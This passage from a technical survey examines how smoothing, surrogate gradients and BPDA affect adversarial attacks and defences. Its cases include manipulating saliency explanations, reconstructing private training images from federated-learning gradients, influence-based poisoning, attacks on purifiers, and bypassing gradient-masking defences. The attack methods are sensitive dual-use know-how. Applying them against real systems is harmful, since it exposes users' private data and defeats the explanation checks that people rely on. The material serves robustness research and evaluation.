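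Ghorbani and colleagues had shown in 2017 that tiny changes to an image can disrupt its explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues call that attack untargeted because it changes the explanation without trying to make it match a chosen picture. An untargeted attack still has to differentiate the explanation, and that derivative is also zero for a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues also used softplus to compute the perturbation, then tested it on the ReLU network.

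Some explanation methods keep their gradient signal with ReLU. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a score backwards through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, so its rules contain the activations. Dombrowski and colleagues found no benefit from raising β gradually for this method, and note that its rules do not explicitly use the second derivative of ReLU.

Integrated Gradients is an intermediate case. It multiplies the difference between the image and a baseline by the average gradient along the line between them. For ReLU(x − 0.1) with a baseline of 0, the explanation at x = 0.3 is 0.2, and it rises with slope 1 as x increases. Part of this rise occurs because a larger share of the line lies beyond the kink. Automatic differentiation misses that part because it treats each gradient on the line as a constant. It returns a slope of 0.67, which is incorrect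 but would still be usable by an attacker.

### Softplus as a defence

The same substitution can protect explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a softplus network whose gradient's length stays above a lower limit, the gradient's direction changes by at most βC times the distance moved along a surface of constant output. C comes from products of whole-layer weight norms, so the bound is likely to be very loose for a deep network, but it does suggest lowering β. For ReLU, β is effectively infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

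Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed computing explanations with softplus at β of about 1, while the classifier keeps using ReLU. With this change, the explanations of manipulated images looked like the originals again. They also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, using β = 0.8 for both the explanations and the attack. The manipulated explanations matched their targets less closely than before, and the changes to the images were about as visible or slightly more so. This test gives better evidence about the defence than one against an attacker who does not know about it.

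However, softplus with β = 1 differs from ReLU by as much as 0.69 at each neuron, so the more stable explanation describes a noticeably different function from the one that classifies the image. Dombrowski and colleagues show that, for a single ReLU neuron, the softplus gradient equals the average of ReLU gradients over randomly shifted inputs. For deeper networks, they report only that smoothing with softplus and averaging over noise give visually similar explanations.

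### Smoothing only the backward pass

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, pursued the opposite goal of changing the predicted class while keeping the explanation harmless-looking, so that a person who checks the explanation notices nothing. Their attack uses PGD within a max-norm bound to minimise the classification loss for the attacker's chosen class plus a multiple of the squared distance between the explanation and a target explanation.

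They ran into the same obstacle with gradient explanations, and wrote that the Hessian is all zero for ReLU networks. This is not quite right, because their definition uses the gradient of a class probability, which includes the softmax's curvature. But that curvature becomes tiny when the network is confident, and the attacker can't use it to find which neurons are about to switch.

Their remedy leaves the forward pass alone and replaces ReLU's slope during backpropagation with

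h(z) = 1 + z/√(z² + τ) for z < 0, and h(z) = z/√(z² + τ) for z ≥ 0,

where τ is a small constant such as 0.0001. Away from zero, h is close to ReLU's slope. At zero, however, the formula as printed drops from 1 to 0, so it is not a smooth approximation to the slope at all. The attack survives this because it mainly needs the derivative of h, which is τ/(z² + τ)^1.5 on both sides. That is exactly twice the second derivative of the smooth function (z + √(z² + τ))/2, and an attack very rarely lands on the jump.

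With τ = 0.0001, the second derivative of that smooth function peaks at 50, the same as for softplus with β = 200, but it falls off much more slowly. At z = 0.1 it is still 0.05, whereas that of softplus is less than a millionth. Neurons somewhat further from their kinks can therefore contribute to the signal.

Zhang and colleagues report that h worked much better than either ReLU's own slope or a sigmoid. Their sigmoid has no sharpness parameter, so it corresponds to softplus with β = 1, which Dombrowski and colleagues recommend for defence. An attack that uses this sigmoid targets the explanation of a rather different network than the ReLU network. The comparison supports using a close approximation to ReLU, but it does not show that h is better than a sharp softplus.

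Other explanation methods did not need this substitute. Class activation mapping, for example, builds an explanation from the outputs of the last convolutional layer. Differentiating that explanation requires only first derivatives of the network, so Zhang and colleagues could apply PGD directly.

### A stability theorem for a smoothed network

Proofs about explanations also use smoothing. Myana and colleagues prove a stability theorem that assumes a Lipschitz gradient, which a ReLU network does not have. In an appendix, they extend the theorem by applying it to f_σ, the average of the network f over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, as in SmoothHess. The gradient of f_σ is Lipschitz with a constant proportional to L_f/σ, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f, and f_σ approaches f as σ goes to zero.

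The proof is valid for f_σ, but the explanation method uses the gradients of f. Making f_σ close to f also weakens the bound. For a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.001 has a length of about 0.39, so f_σ and f could differ by up to 0.39L_f. At that σ, the standard bound on the gradient's Lipschitz constant is about 800L_f, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

The theorem's bound has one term for the change in the network's response and another for the change in the weights that the method gives to different pixels. A temperature τ (unrelated to the constant in h) controls only the second term. As σ goes to zero, both terms grow without limit, but to first order in the perturbation their ratio approaches L_f²/τ. The theory therefore still suggests that a higher temperature makes the explanation more stable, but it doesn't guarantee any finite level of stability for the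 ReLU network.

The experimental support is more direct: the method's stability gains on ReLU networks also held up under adversarial perturbations.

### Recovering training data from weight gradients

Gradient inversion reconstructs private examples in federated learning, where several participants train a shared network and each sends a server only the weight gradient computed on its own data.

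Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a random image x′ and a random label y′ and compute the weight gradient that they would produce. If G is the gradient that the victim sent, the attack adjusts x′ and y′ to minimise

‖∇_W ℓ(x′, y′) − G‖².

The objective contains a gradient with respect to the weights W, and the attack differentiates it with respect to x′, so the attack requires the mixed second derivative ∂²ℓ/∂W∂x′. Zhu and colleagues call it "a mild assumption" that the network is twice differentiable and say that most modern models satisfy it. But in their image experiments, they replaced every ReLU in ResNet-56 with a sigmoid and removed the strides because their algorithm required a twice-differentiable model.

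Neither change was necessary for the derivative to exist. A strided convolution skips positions, but it is still linear and therefore smooth. Removing the strides may have helped because it leaves larger feature maps and loses less information about the image. For ReLU, the one-layer derivation shows that the mixed derivative exists almost everywhere and is usually not zero.

ReLU does cause a different problem, because neuron j's weight gradient jumps from zero to eⱼx′ when the neuron switches on. The matching objective then jumps too, which it does not do with sigmoids. Zhu and colleagues minimised this objective with L-BFGS, which estimates curvature by comparing gradients at successive points. If a neuron switches between two points, the comparison can give a very inaccurate estimate.

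The language experiments used BERT, whose usual activation is the smooth GELU. The attack reconstructed the continuous vectors that represent words, then matched each one to the word with the nearest vector. After 30 iterations, it recovered three sentences from a conference website with a few mistakes. On images, the mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method. All of these networks had random weights, which makes inversion easier.

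### Inverting the gradients of ReLU networks

Geiping and colleagues reconstructed recognisable ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152 without replacing its ReLU activations. The quality varied a great deal. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

The attack maximises the cosine between the two gradients instead of minimising the squared distance between them. A trained network makes only small errors on examples it has learned, so every eⱼ is small and the gradient is short. The cosine uses only the gradient's direction, which still depends on the image. The attack also penalises noisy images and replaces L-BFGS with Adam, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients. Adam receives only the sign of each component of the objective's gradient.

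Geiping and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the reconstructions in decibels. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, and a PSNR of 40 to an error of 0.01.

| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.3 | 18.0 |
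| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.9 | 14.0 |

The older approach was far better on the untrained sigmoid network, so smoothness can help an attacker a great deal. But smoothness alone does not explain the approach's success, because it lost most of its advantage once the network was trained, even though the activation was still a sigmoid. The ResNet also differs from the small network in depth and architecture, so the table can't isolate the effect of ReLU.

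A separate test changed one component of the attack at a time on a trained ResNet-18. Going back to L-BFGS lowered the PSNR from 20.1 to 5.1, while going back to the squared distance lowered it only to 15.1. Geiping and colleagues argue that L-BFGS in effect needs third derivatives of the network, which it cannot estimate well when the derivatives of ReLU are discontinuous. The result fits this explanation, but confirming it would require repeating the test on a ResNet-18 with a smooth activation.

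### An attack that works only with sigmoid

A later evaluation found an inversion attack whose success does depend on the activation function. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested CI-Net, which adjusts the weights of an image-generating network until the generated image produces the victim's gradient. CI-Net reconstructed images well from a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations but failed with ReLU, leaky ReLU, randomised leaky ReLU, tanh and GELU.

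Guo and colleagues attribute this pattern to sigmoid's near-linearity. They measured the inputs to the activation functions and found that most lay between −2 and 2, where sigmoid is roughly a straight line and the other functions are not. A lack of derivatives cannot explain the pattern, because tanh and GELU are as smooth as sigmoid.

Sigmoid is only roughly linear, since its slope falls by 58%, from 0.25 at zero to 0.105 at 2. Over the same range, tanh's slope falls by 93%. Because tanh(x/2) equals 2S(x) − 1, where S is the sigmoid, a tanh network with halved inputs would be as linear as a sigmoid network. If CI-Net succeeded on such a network, this would support the near-linearity explanation. Until someone tests this, near-linearity remains a plausible but unestablished explanation for why smooth activations fail.

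Together, the evaluation and the results of Geiping and colleagues show that smoothness is neither necessary for gradient inversion in general nor sufficient for this attack. Guo and colleagues advise users to avoid sigmoid. Most current networks already use other activations, at least in their hidden layers, so this advice protects against only this attack.

The same evaluation includes an attack that benefits from ReLU's kink. In Robbing the Fed, a malicious server adds a fully connected ReLU layer at the start of the network. All its neurons measure the same property of an image, such as brightness, but each switches on at a different cutoff. An image brighter than one cutoff but not the next activates the first neuron but not the second. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's removes the contributions of all brighter images. If only one image lies between the two cutoffs,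 dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient gives that image exactly.

With 1,000 cutoffs and batches of 64 images, this attack recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images on each of three datasets. A softplus layer would separate the images less cleanly because softplus neurons never switch off completely, so every image would contribute to every gradient. However, participants can detect the added layer.

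Guo and colleagues also tested the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which needs no such tampering. Larger batches, higher resolution and further training all made it less effective. Deeper networks were also harder to attack, whereas Geiping and colleagues had found that depth made little difference. In Guo and colleagues' tests, reconstructing one image from a ResNet-50 was harder than reconstructing a batch of 64 images from a ResNet-18.

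Guo and colleagues explain the effects of batch size and resolution by proving an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of each. The theorem assumes that the matching objective is L-smooth and strongly convex. ResNet-18 with ReLU violates the smoothness assumption because the objective jumps when a neuron switches. Strong convexity would rule out multiple local minima, which Guo and colleagues blame for the difficulty of attacking complicated networks. The experiments agree with the predicted trends, but the theorem does not apply to the networks tested.

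### Influence functions and data poisoning

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example were missing, without training it again. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights θ, and let n be the number of examples. Removing example z changes the weights by about

Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z).

The product of Δθ and the gradient of a test example's loss then estimates the change in that loss. A poisoning attacker can differentiate this estimate with respect to a training image to find how to alter the image so that the trained model misclassifies the test example. Like gradient inversion, this step differentiates a weight gradient with respect to an input, so ReLU does not remove the signal. But the estimate also contains H⁻¹, and H does not include the kinks in ReLU.

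*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) shows how a non-differentiable loss can make influence estimates inaccurate. The example is a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the classifier's score for the correct class. With the derivatives at the kink set to 0, the estimates exaggerated the influence of individual examples because the second derivative contains no information about how close an example is to the kink.

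A one-parameter case shows how large the exaggeration can be. Suppose that 100 identical examples each have the loss max(0, 1 − θ), and that training minimises their average plus 0.05θ². The minimum is at θ = 1, on the kink. It stays there when one example is removed, because the other 99 have the same loss. But if the optimiser stops just below 1, each example's loss has slope −1 and H is 0.1, so the formula predicts that removing one example changes θ by −0.1.

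For computing influence, Koh and Liang replaced the hinge with

t · log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which is softplus with β = 1/t, applied to 1 − s. In the one-parameter case with t = 0.1, the trained θ moves to about 1.2, but H rises to 1.15 and the slope shrinks to −0.12. The predicted change is now −0.001, close to the true value of zero. Koh and Liang likewise found that estimates from the smoothed loss could predict what happened when they retrained the original classifier without an example. They suggest treating other non-differentiable models in the same way.

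In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) use smoothing functions to extend influence analysis to non-smooth networks, including ReLU networks. They study a defensive training method for regression that gives less weight to examples with very large errors. They prove that it bounds the influence of any single example, however extreme, and that, in the limit of large samples, it tolerates contamination of up to half the data. Ordinary least-squares training has neither property when the noise is Gaussian.

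An influence function describes the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination, so bounded influence does not by itself limit what an attacker can do with many coordinated examples. The result on contaminated samples is more relevant to such an attacker, but it guarantees only that the estimates do not break down completely. A poisoned model could meet that guarantee and still misclassify the attacker's target input or, in regression, badly mispredict it.

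### Backpropagating through a gradient-based purifier

Some defences place a gradient inside the system under attack. A purifier tries to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before the classifier sees it. One kind uses an energy-based model, a network U that gives low values to images resembling its training data. It repeatedly moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise:

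xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2)∇U(xₖ) + ηnₖ,

where η sets the step size and nₖ is random noise. The defence that Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, examined takes 1,500 such steps.

An attacker has to differentiate through all 1,500 purification steps to attack the whole system. The Jacobian of one step is I − (η²/2)∇²U, where I is the identity matrix. If U uses leaky ReLU, ∇²U is zero almost everywhere, so every Jacobian is the identity, and so is their product. Backpropagation therefore returns the same gradient as it would if the purifier only shifted each image by a fixed amount.

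This gradient is correct almost everywhere but of little use to an attacker. The purifier's shift changes when an image crosses a kink, and over a real attack step those changes can determine whether the purifier removes the perturbation.

Attackers often use the same approximation deliberately. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but replaces its difficult parts with something simpler during backpropagation, in this case the identity. Du and colleagues point out that full backpropagation through the leaky ReLU purifier is equivalent to BPDA, so the extra work gives an attacker no advantage.

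They therefore trained a new energy-based model with the same structure but a smooth activation,

0.51x + 0.49√(x² + 0.0001) − 0.0049.

The smooth activation function has a slope close to 0.02 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and its rounded corner is about as sharp as the one Zhang and colleagues used in attacks on explanations. Its second derivatives are now nonzero, so backpropagation can follow how the purifier responds to the image. To fit the 1,500 steps into memory, the attack stores only the intermediate images and recomputes everything else as needed.

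The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under max-norm attacks with ε = 8/255. The attacks average gradients over 20 random runs of the purifier, and the reported predictions average over 50 runs.

| Purifier | No attack | BPDA | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous diffusion model | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Discrete diffusion model | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based model, smooth activation | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
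| Energy-based model, leaky ReLU | 81.1% | 53.5% | Equivalent to BPDA |

For the smooth energy-based model, using the full gradient instead of BPDA reduces accuracy by 44 percentage points, so the second derivatives contain much information that BPDA discards. The gap is equally large for the continuous diffusion model, but a full-gradient attack on a diffusion purifier needs only first derivatives of the network, because the network outputs the denoising direction itself. The smooth activation SiLU in these models is therefore not essential to the attack, as it is for an energy-based model.

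Du and colleagues offer a second explanation for the failure with leaky ReLU. Its slope for negative inputs is 0.05, so a gradient that passes through five inactive layers is multiplied by 0.05⁵, or about 0.0000003. Unlike leaky ReLU's zero second derivative, this can't explain why the smooth version is easier to attack, because the smooth version's slope of 0.02 would shrink the gradient even more.

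The experiment does not establish how robust the leaky ReLU purifier is. Du and colleagues compare the 6.1% with the 54.9% reported for the energy-based defence, but these figures come from two separately trained models. BPDA gave similar results for both when it used the same adaptive step size (55.1% for the smooth model and 53.5% for the leaky ReLU model), which suggests that the original may be just as vulnerable. A direct test would follow the method used against explanations, keeping the trained leaky ReLU model, using the smooth activation only to compute the attack, and running the resulting images through the original purifier. Du and colleagues leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

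## Layers that are flat or jump

Backpropagation through the leaky ReLU purifier gave a derivative that was correct almost everywhere but of little use to the attacker, because the second derivatives were zero. First derivatives, which nearly every gradient-based attack depends on, can also be correct almost everywhere but of little use because they are zero.

Two kinds of layer can make the gradient at the input zero even when the loss changes a great deal within the perturbation budget. A saturated layer, such as a sigmoid with a large input, has a positive slope, but the slope can be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A layer made of steps, such as one that rounds its inputs, has a slope of exactly zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it has no slope.

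### Saturated sigmoids

A saturated neuron has a very small slope, about 0.000045 for sigmoid at x = 10, but this need not stop an attack. If every path from the input to the loss runs through the same saturated neuron, the gradient shrinks but keeps its direction, and FGSM uses only the signs of its components. If only some neurons are saturated, the gradient mostly reflects the other neurons, so the attacker can miss a change that would bring a saturated neuron back into its steep range.

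Rounding is a more serious obstacle. In 32-bit arithmetic, S(x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 17, so the computed slope S(1 − S) is 0. The limit is about 8 at 16 bits and 37 at 64 bits. The true slope is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at both x = 17 and x = −17, but software computes it correctly at −17 because floating-point numbers are much closer together near 0 than near 1. An attacker can therefore recover the lost slope by computing the equivalent expression S(x)·S(−x).

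Higher derivatives at zero do not help an attacker cross sigmoid's flat range, because that range lies beyond |x| = π, where the Taylor series around zero diverges. At x = 4, sigmoid equals 0.98, but truncating the series after the first, third, fifth and seventh powers gives 1.50, 0.17, 2.30 and −1.15.

### Defensive distillation

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, a defence that turned out to work by saturating the softmax. They trained a network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature T, such as 100. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce the first network's probabilities, and set T back to 1 when they used the second network. On MNIST, this cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from about 96% to under 0.5%.

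A distilled network is trained with its logits divided by a temperature T, so it learns larger logits. At test time, the logits are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner found an average logit magnitude of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. With logits that large, the softmax returns probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient.

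Multiplying both logits of the two-input network by 100 has the same effect. At (1, 0.5) they become 150 and 100, and the probability of the wrong class is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The true input gradient is tiny but still points along (−1, 3). In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1, so that class's logit contributes nothing to the computed gradient. Only the term from the wrong class's logit remains, and it points along (1, 2). An FGSM step of 0.2 therefore leads to (1.2, 0.7) instead of (0.8, 0.7), and the predicted class stays the same. If the logits differ by more than about 104, the remaining term also rounds to zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged.

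But the network is no harder to fool, because multiplying all the logits by 100 never changes which one is largest. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an attacker can bypass the saturated softmax by attacking the logits. In the example, the margin between the logits has the gradient (100, −300), so an attack that lowers the margin moves to (0.8, 0.7) and succeeds. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses such a margin and succeeded in 100% of cases on both distilled and ordinary networks. Dividing the logits by T again before computing the loss would also restore the gradient.

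### A gradient for a rounded input

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking. A step function can mask gradients more thoroughly, because its derivative is zero at any numerical precision.

Suppose a defence h rounds each input of the original two-input network f to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Rounding leaves the input (1, 0.5) unchanged. The derivative of h is zero wherever it exists, so by the chain rule the gradient of f(h(x)) is also zero, and FGSM does not change the input.

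BPDA, the approximation that Du and colleagues compared with full backpropagation, avoids this problem. Because h(x) is close to x, the attacker can treat h as the identity in the backward pass, which gives the gradient of f at the rounded input h(x). Researchers who train networks with rounded weights or binary neurons use the same method, which they call a straight-through estimator.

| Backward pass | Gradient at (1, 0.5) | FGSM with ε = 0.2 | After rounding | Predicted class |
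|---|---|---|---|---|
| True derivative of h | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1 |
| BPDA with the identity | (−0.38, 1.13) | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.75, 0.75) | 2 |

The BPDA gradient is a guess about how the defended network changes over a distance longer than one rounding step, not the network's derivative. The attacker checks the guess by running the real defence.

PGD can use the same gradient with smaller steps. With a step size of 0.05, the first two steps reach (0.9, 0.6), which still rounds to (1, 0.5), so the loss does not change. The third step reaches (0.85, 0.65), which rounds to (0.75, 0.75), and the prediction flips. An attack that kept only the steps that raised the loss would never reach the third step.

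The rounding itself gives little protection, because it removes some small changes but magnifies others. At (1, 0.5), an attack with any budget above 0.125 can change the prediction, with or without rounding. At (1, 0.4), rounding raises the necessary budget from 0.2 to 0.225, but at (1, 0.6), rounding lowers it from 0.05 to 0.025.

### Defences that masked gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA and attacked nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used non-differentiable steps, some made random choices at test time, and some ran such long computations that gradients vanished or exploded during backpropagation. To attack the defences that made random choices, they averaged the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

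They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The table shows the accuracy that remained after the attacks. Where the inventors had combined a defence with adversarial training, the table shows the result without that training.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
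| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 55% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which of several levels the value exceeds. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 79% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step at each level with a smooth ramp in the backward pass, and their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. In the same study, a network trained with PGD but without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding may have made the network weaker.

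BPDA needs a smooth function that stays close to the real layer, and there is no obvious one for k-winners-take-all. This activation, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed as a defence in 2020, keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the values (0.51, 0.50) become (0.51, 0), and raising the second value by 0.02 changes the output to (0, 0.52). Unlike a rounding step, the activation has a useful slope between jumps, equal to 1 for the winners. But a small change to the image can alter the set of winners in many layers, so the gradient is valid only over a very short distance.

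Xiao and colleagues reported about 52% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradients, later reduced this to 18.5%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) reduced the defence's accuracy to below 1% by estimating a smoothed gradient from the network's outputs on many slightly perturbed copies of each image. The averaging recovered the overall trend of the loss, which the exact gradient between two jumps does not show.

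### The dispute over CLEVER

Gradient masking can also mislead a robustness score that does not involve an attack. CLEVER, which Weng and others proposed in 2018, estimates a distance within which no adversarial example exists. Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class's logit and that of another class. If the gradient of m is never longer than L within a distance R of the image x₀, then m cannot fall below zero within a distance of

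min(m(x₀)/L, R).

For the two-input network at (1, 0.5), the margin is 0.5. Under a max-norm budget, the gradient is measured by the sum of its absolute values, which is 4. The formula gives 0.5/4 = 0.125, which is exactly the budget at which the prediction changes. The bound also holds for ReLU networks because they are Lipschitz.

Nobody knows L for a large network, so CLEVER computes gradients at many random points near the image. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in that region from the largest sampled gradients.

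Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER estimates a lower bound but does not prove one. If a staircase function processes the input, every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant L is then zero, and the score rises to its maximum, R, however fragile the network is. In principle, every network run in finite-precision arithmetic has this problem, because a program that maps finitely many inputs to finitely many outputs computes a staircase function.

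Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network works. It uses backpropagation, which applies the derivative rules of the ideal function, so the tiny steps that rounding creates do not affect it as they would affect finite differences. On a staircase, a finite-difference estimate is usually zero and becomes very large only when a short interval happens to contain a jump, although they write that it becomes infinite. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax but not saturated sigmoids inside the network. For a staircase at the input, they proposed using BPDA.

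The test used DenseNet-121 and 100 ImageNet photographs. One transformation reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at 75% quality. The table shows the average Euclidean CLEVER score for three choices of the other class.

| Transformation | Second most likely class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3 bits per colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
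| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

With BPDA, the transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so they no longer made the network look more robust. This addresses the criticism about zero gradients, but the score is still not a lower bound, because BPDA measures how steep f is and ignores the jumps in h. In the rounding example, the score at (1, 0.6) would still be 0.125, even though a change of just over 0.025 flips the prediction.

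The jumps can be large for photographs too. Reducing a colour value to 3 bits turns 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged, so raising a value from 31 to 32 changes the network's input by 32 levels instead of one. In a 224 × 224 image, about 4,700 colour values would be one level below such a jump if the last five bits were evenly distributed. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, raising 600 of these by one level is a perturbation of length 0.096, which is below the average score of 0.102 but moves the network's input by 3.1.

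Weng and colleagues also derived a score for twice-differentiable classifiers. Let b be the length of the margin's gradient at x₀ and a the largest norm of its Hessian within the distance R. At a distance δ, the margin is at least m(x₀) − bδ − aδ²/2, which stays non-negative up to

δ = (−b + √(b² + 2a·m(x₀)))/a.

On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations, the average score for the least likely class was 0.057 with the original formula and 0.051 with the Hessian. For a random class, the averages were 0.049 and 0.036. When the other class was the second most likely one, the Hessian gave the higher score for 82% of images, so neither formula is always better. All the averages were well below the perturbations the Carlini–Wagner attack needed, as a lower bound should be.

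The Hessian version cannot be applied directly to a ReLU network. If the margin is 0.2 − ReLU(x − 0.1), the first and second derivatives at x = 0 are zero, and the Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The formula then places no limit on δ below R, although the margin reaches zero at x = 0.3. The original formula gives a valid bound of 0.2 if the sample includes a point beyond the kink at x = 0.1.

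### Choosing a surrogate gradient for spiking networks

A spiking neural network has a step function in every neuron. The network processes an input over several time steps, often four or eight. Each neuron adds incoming signals to a running total called its membrane potential, part of which may leak away between steps. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a spike, whose value is always 1, and resets.

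The design saves energy because binary spikes require additions but no multiplications. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) cite figures of 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication plus an addition on an older type of chip.

Spiking networks usually train with a surrogate gradient, a bump-shaped function that replaces the derivative of the step in the backward pass. This is BPDA at every neuron and every time step. A common choice is

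g(u) = α / (2(1 + (παu/2)²)),

where u is the potential minus the threshold and α controls sharpness. With α = 2, a neuron at u = −0.4 gets 39% of the slope of a neuron exactly at the threshold. With α = 20, it gets 0.6%. The trade-off is the same as with softplus in attacks on explanations: a sharper surrogate is closer to the real function, but fewer neurons contribute to the gradient.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) justifies such bump-shaped surrogates in its supplementary material. It takes the slope of the step between two points on either side of the current potential, then averages over random distances between the points. A surrogate is therefore a finite-step slope, which can be informative where the exact derivative is not. The proposed attack adapts the surrogate to the membrane potentials, for when the attacker does not know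 which surrogate the defender used in training.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that the choice strongly affected attack success, whereas earlier work had found that it mattered much less for training. Even so, reusing the training surrogate is common practice, according to Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. They warn that this can make a network look safer than it is, so they vary the surrogate's shape and width and count the attack as successful if any version works.

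*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) had already used such an ensemble. The ensemble reduced the accuracy of one of its networks to 19.7%, while an attack that differentiates average firing rates instead of individual spikes reduced it to 26.5%. *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) introduced the firing-rate attack and reported that it beat the usual surrogate.

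Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, instead choose a different sharpness α for every neuron, time step and image. For a neuron at distance |u| from its threshold, they compute the fraction of the bump's area that lies within |u| of the threshold. A fraction near 1 means the neuron gets almost no gradient. They prove that the average fraction stays below a chosen limit A if α is at most a constant divided by the average |u|. For the surrogate above and A = 0.87, the constant is about 3.1, and a neuron at its average distance gets about 4% of the peak slope.

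The attack keeps a running average of |u| for each neuron as the image changes and uses it to update α. Wang, Zhao and colleagues combined it with SA-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and a separate step size for each pixel. The table gives attack success rates on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks after 100 steps with ε = 8/255. Adaptive PGD is the first component of AutoAttack. Parallel spiking neurons have learned thresholds and never reset.

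| Gradient | Standard neurons, adaptive PGD | Standard neurons, SA-PGD | Parallel neurons, adaptive PGD | Parallel neurons, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates | 63.9% | 65.1% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Potential-dependent surrogate | 69.3% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.3% |
| Training surrogate | 75.4% | 75.1% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Firing rates and spike timing | 77.2% | 79.5% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
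| Adaptive sharpness | 84.1% | 88.4% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Part of the adaptive attack's gain comes from simple tuning. With SA-PGD on standard neurons, searching for the best single α raised the success rate from 75.1% to 84.0%, and adapting α for each neuron added another 4.4 points.

The firing-rate and potential-dependent attacks did worse than the training surrogate, contrary to earlier reports. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that the earlier comparisons used only 10 steps of PGD, which may have favoured methods that raise the loss quickly at first. In the supplement to the published version, *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the adaptive attack starts to converge only at about 1,000 steps.

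### Testing spiking defences for gradient masking

Two recent defences train spiking networks so that membrane potentials stay away from the threshold. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) penalises the share of potentials that lie where the surrogate is nonzero. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises potentials near the threshold and adds random noise to each neuron.

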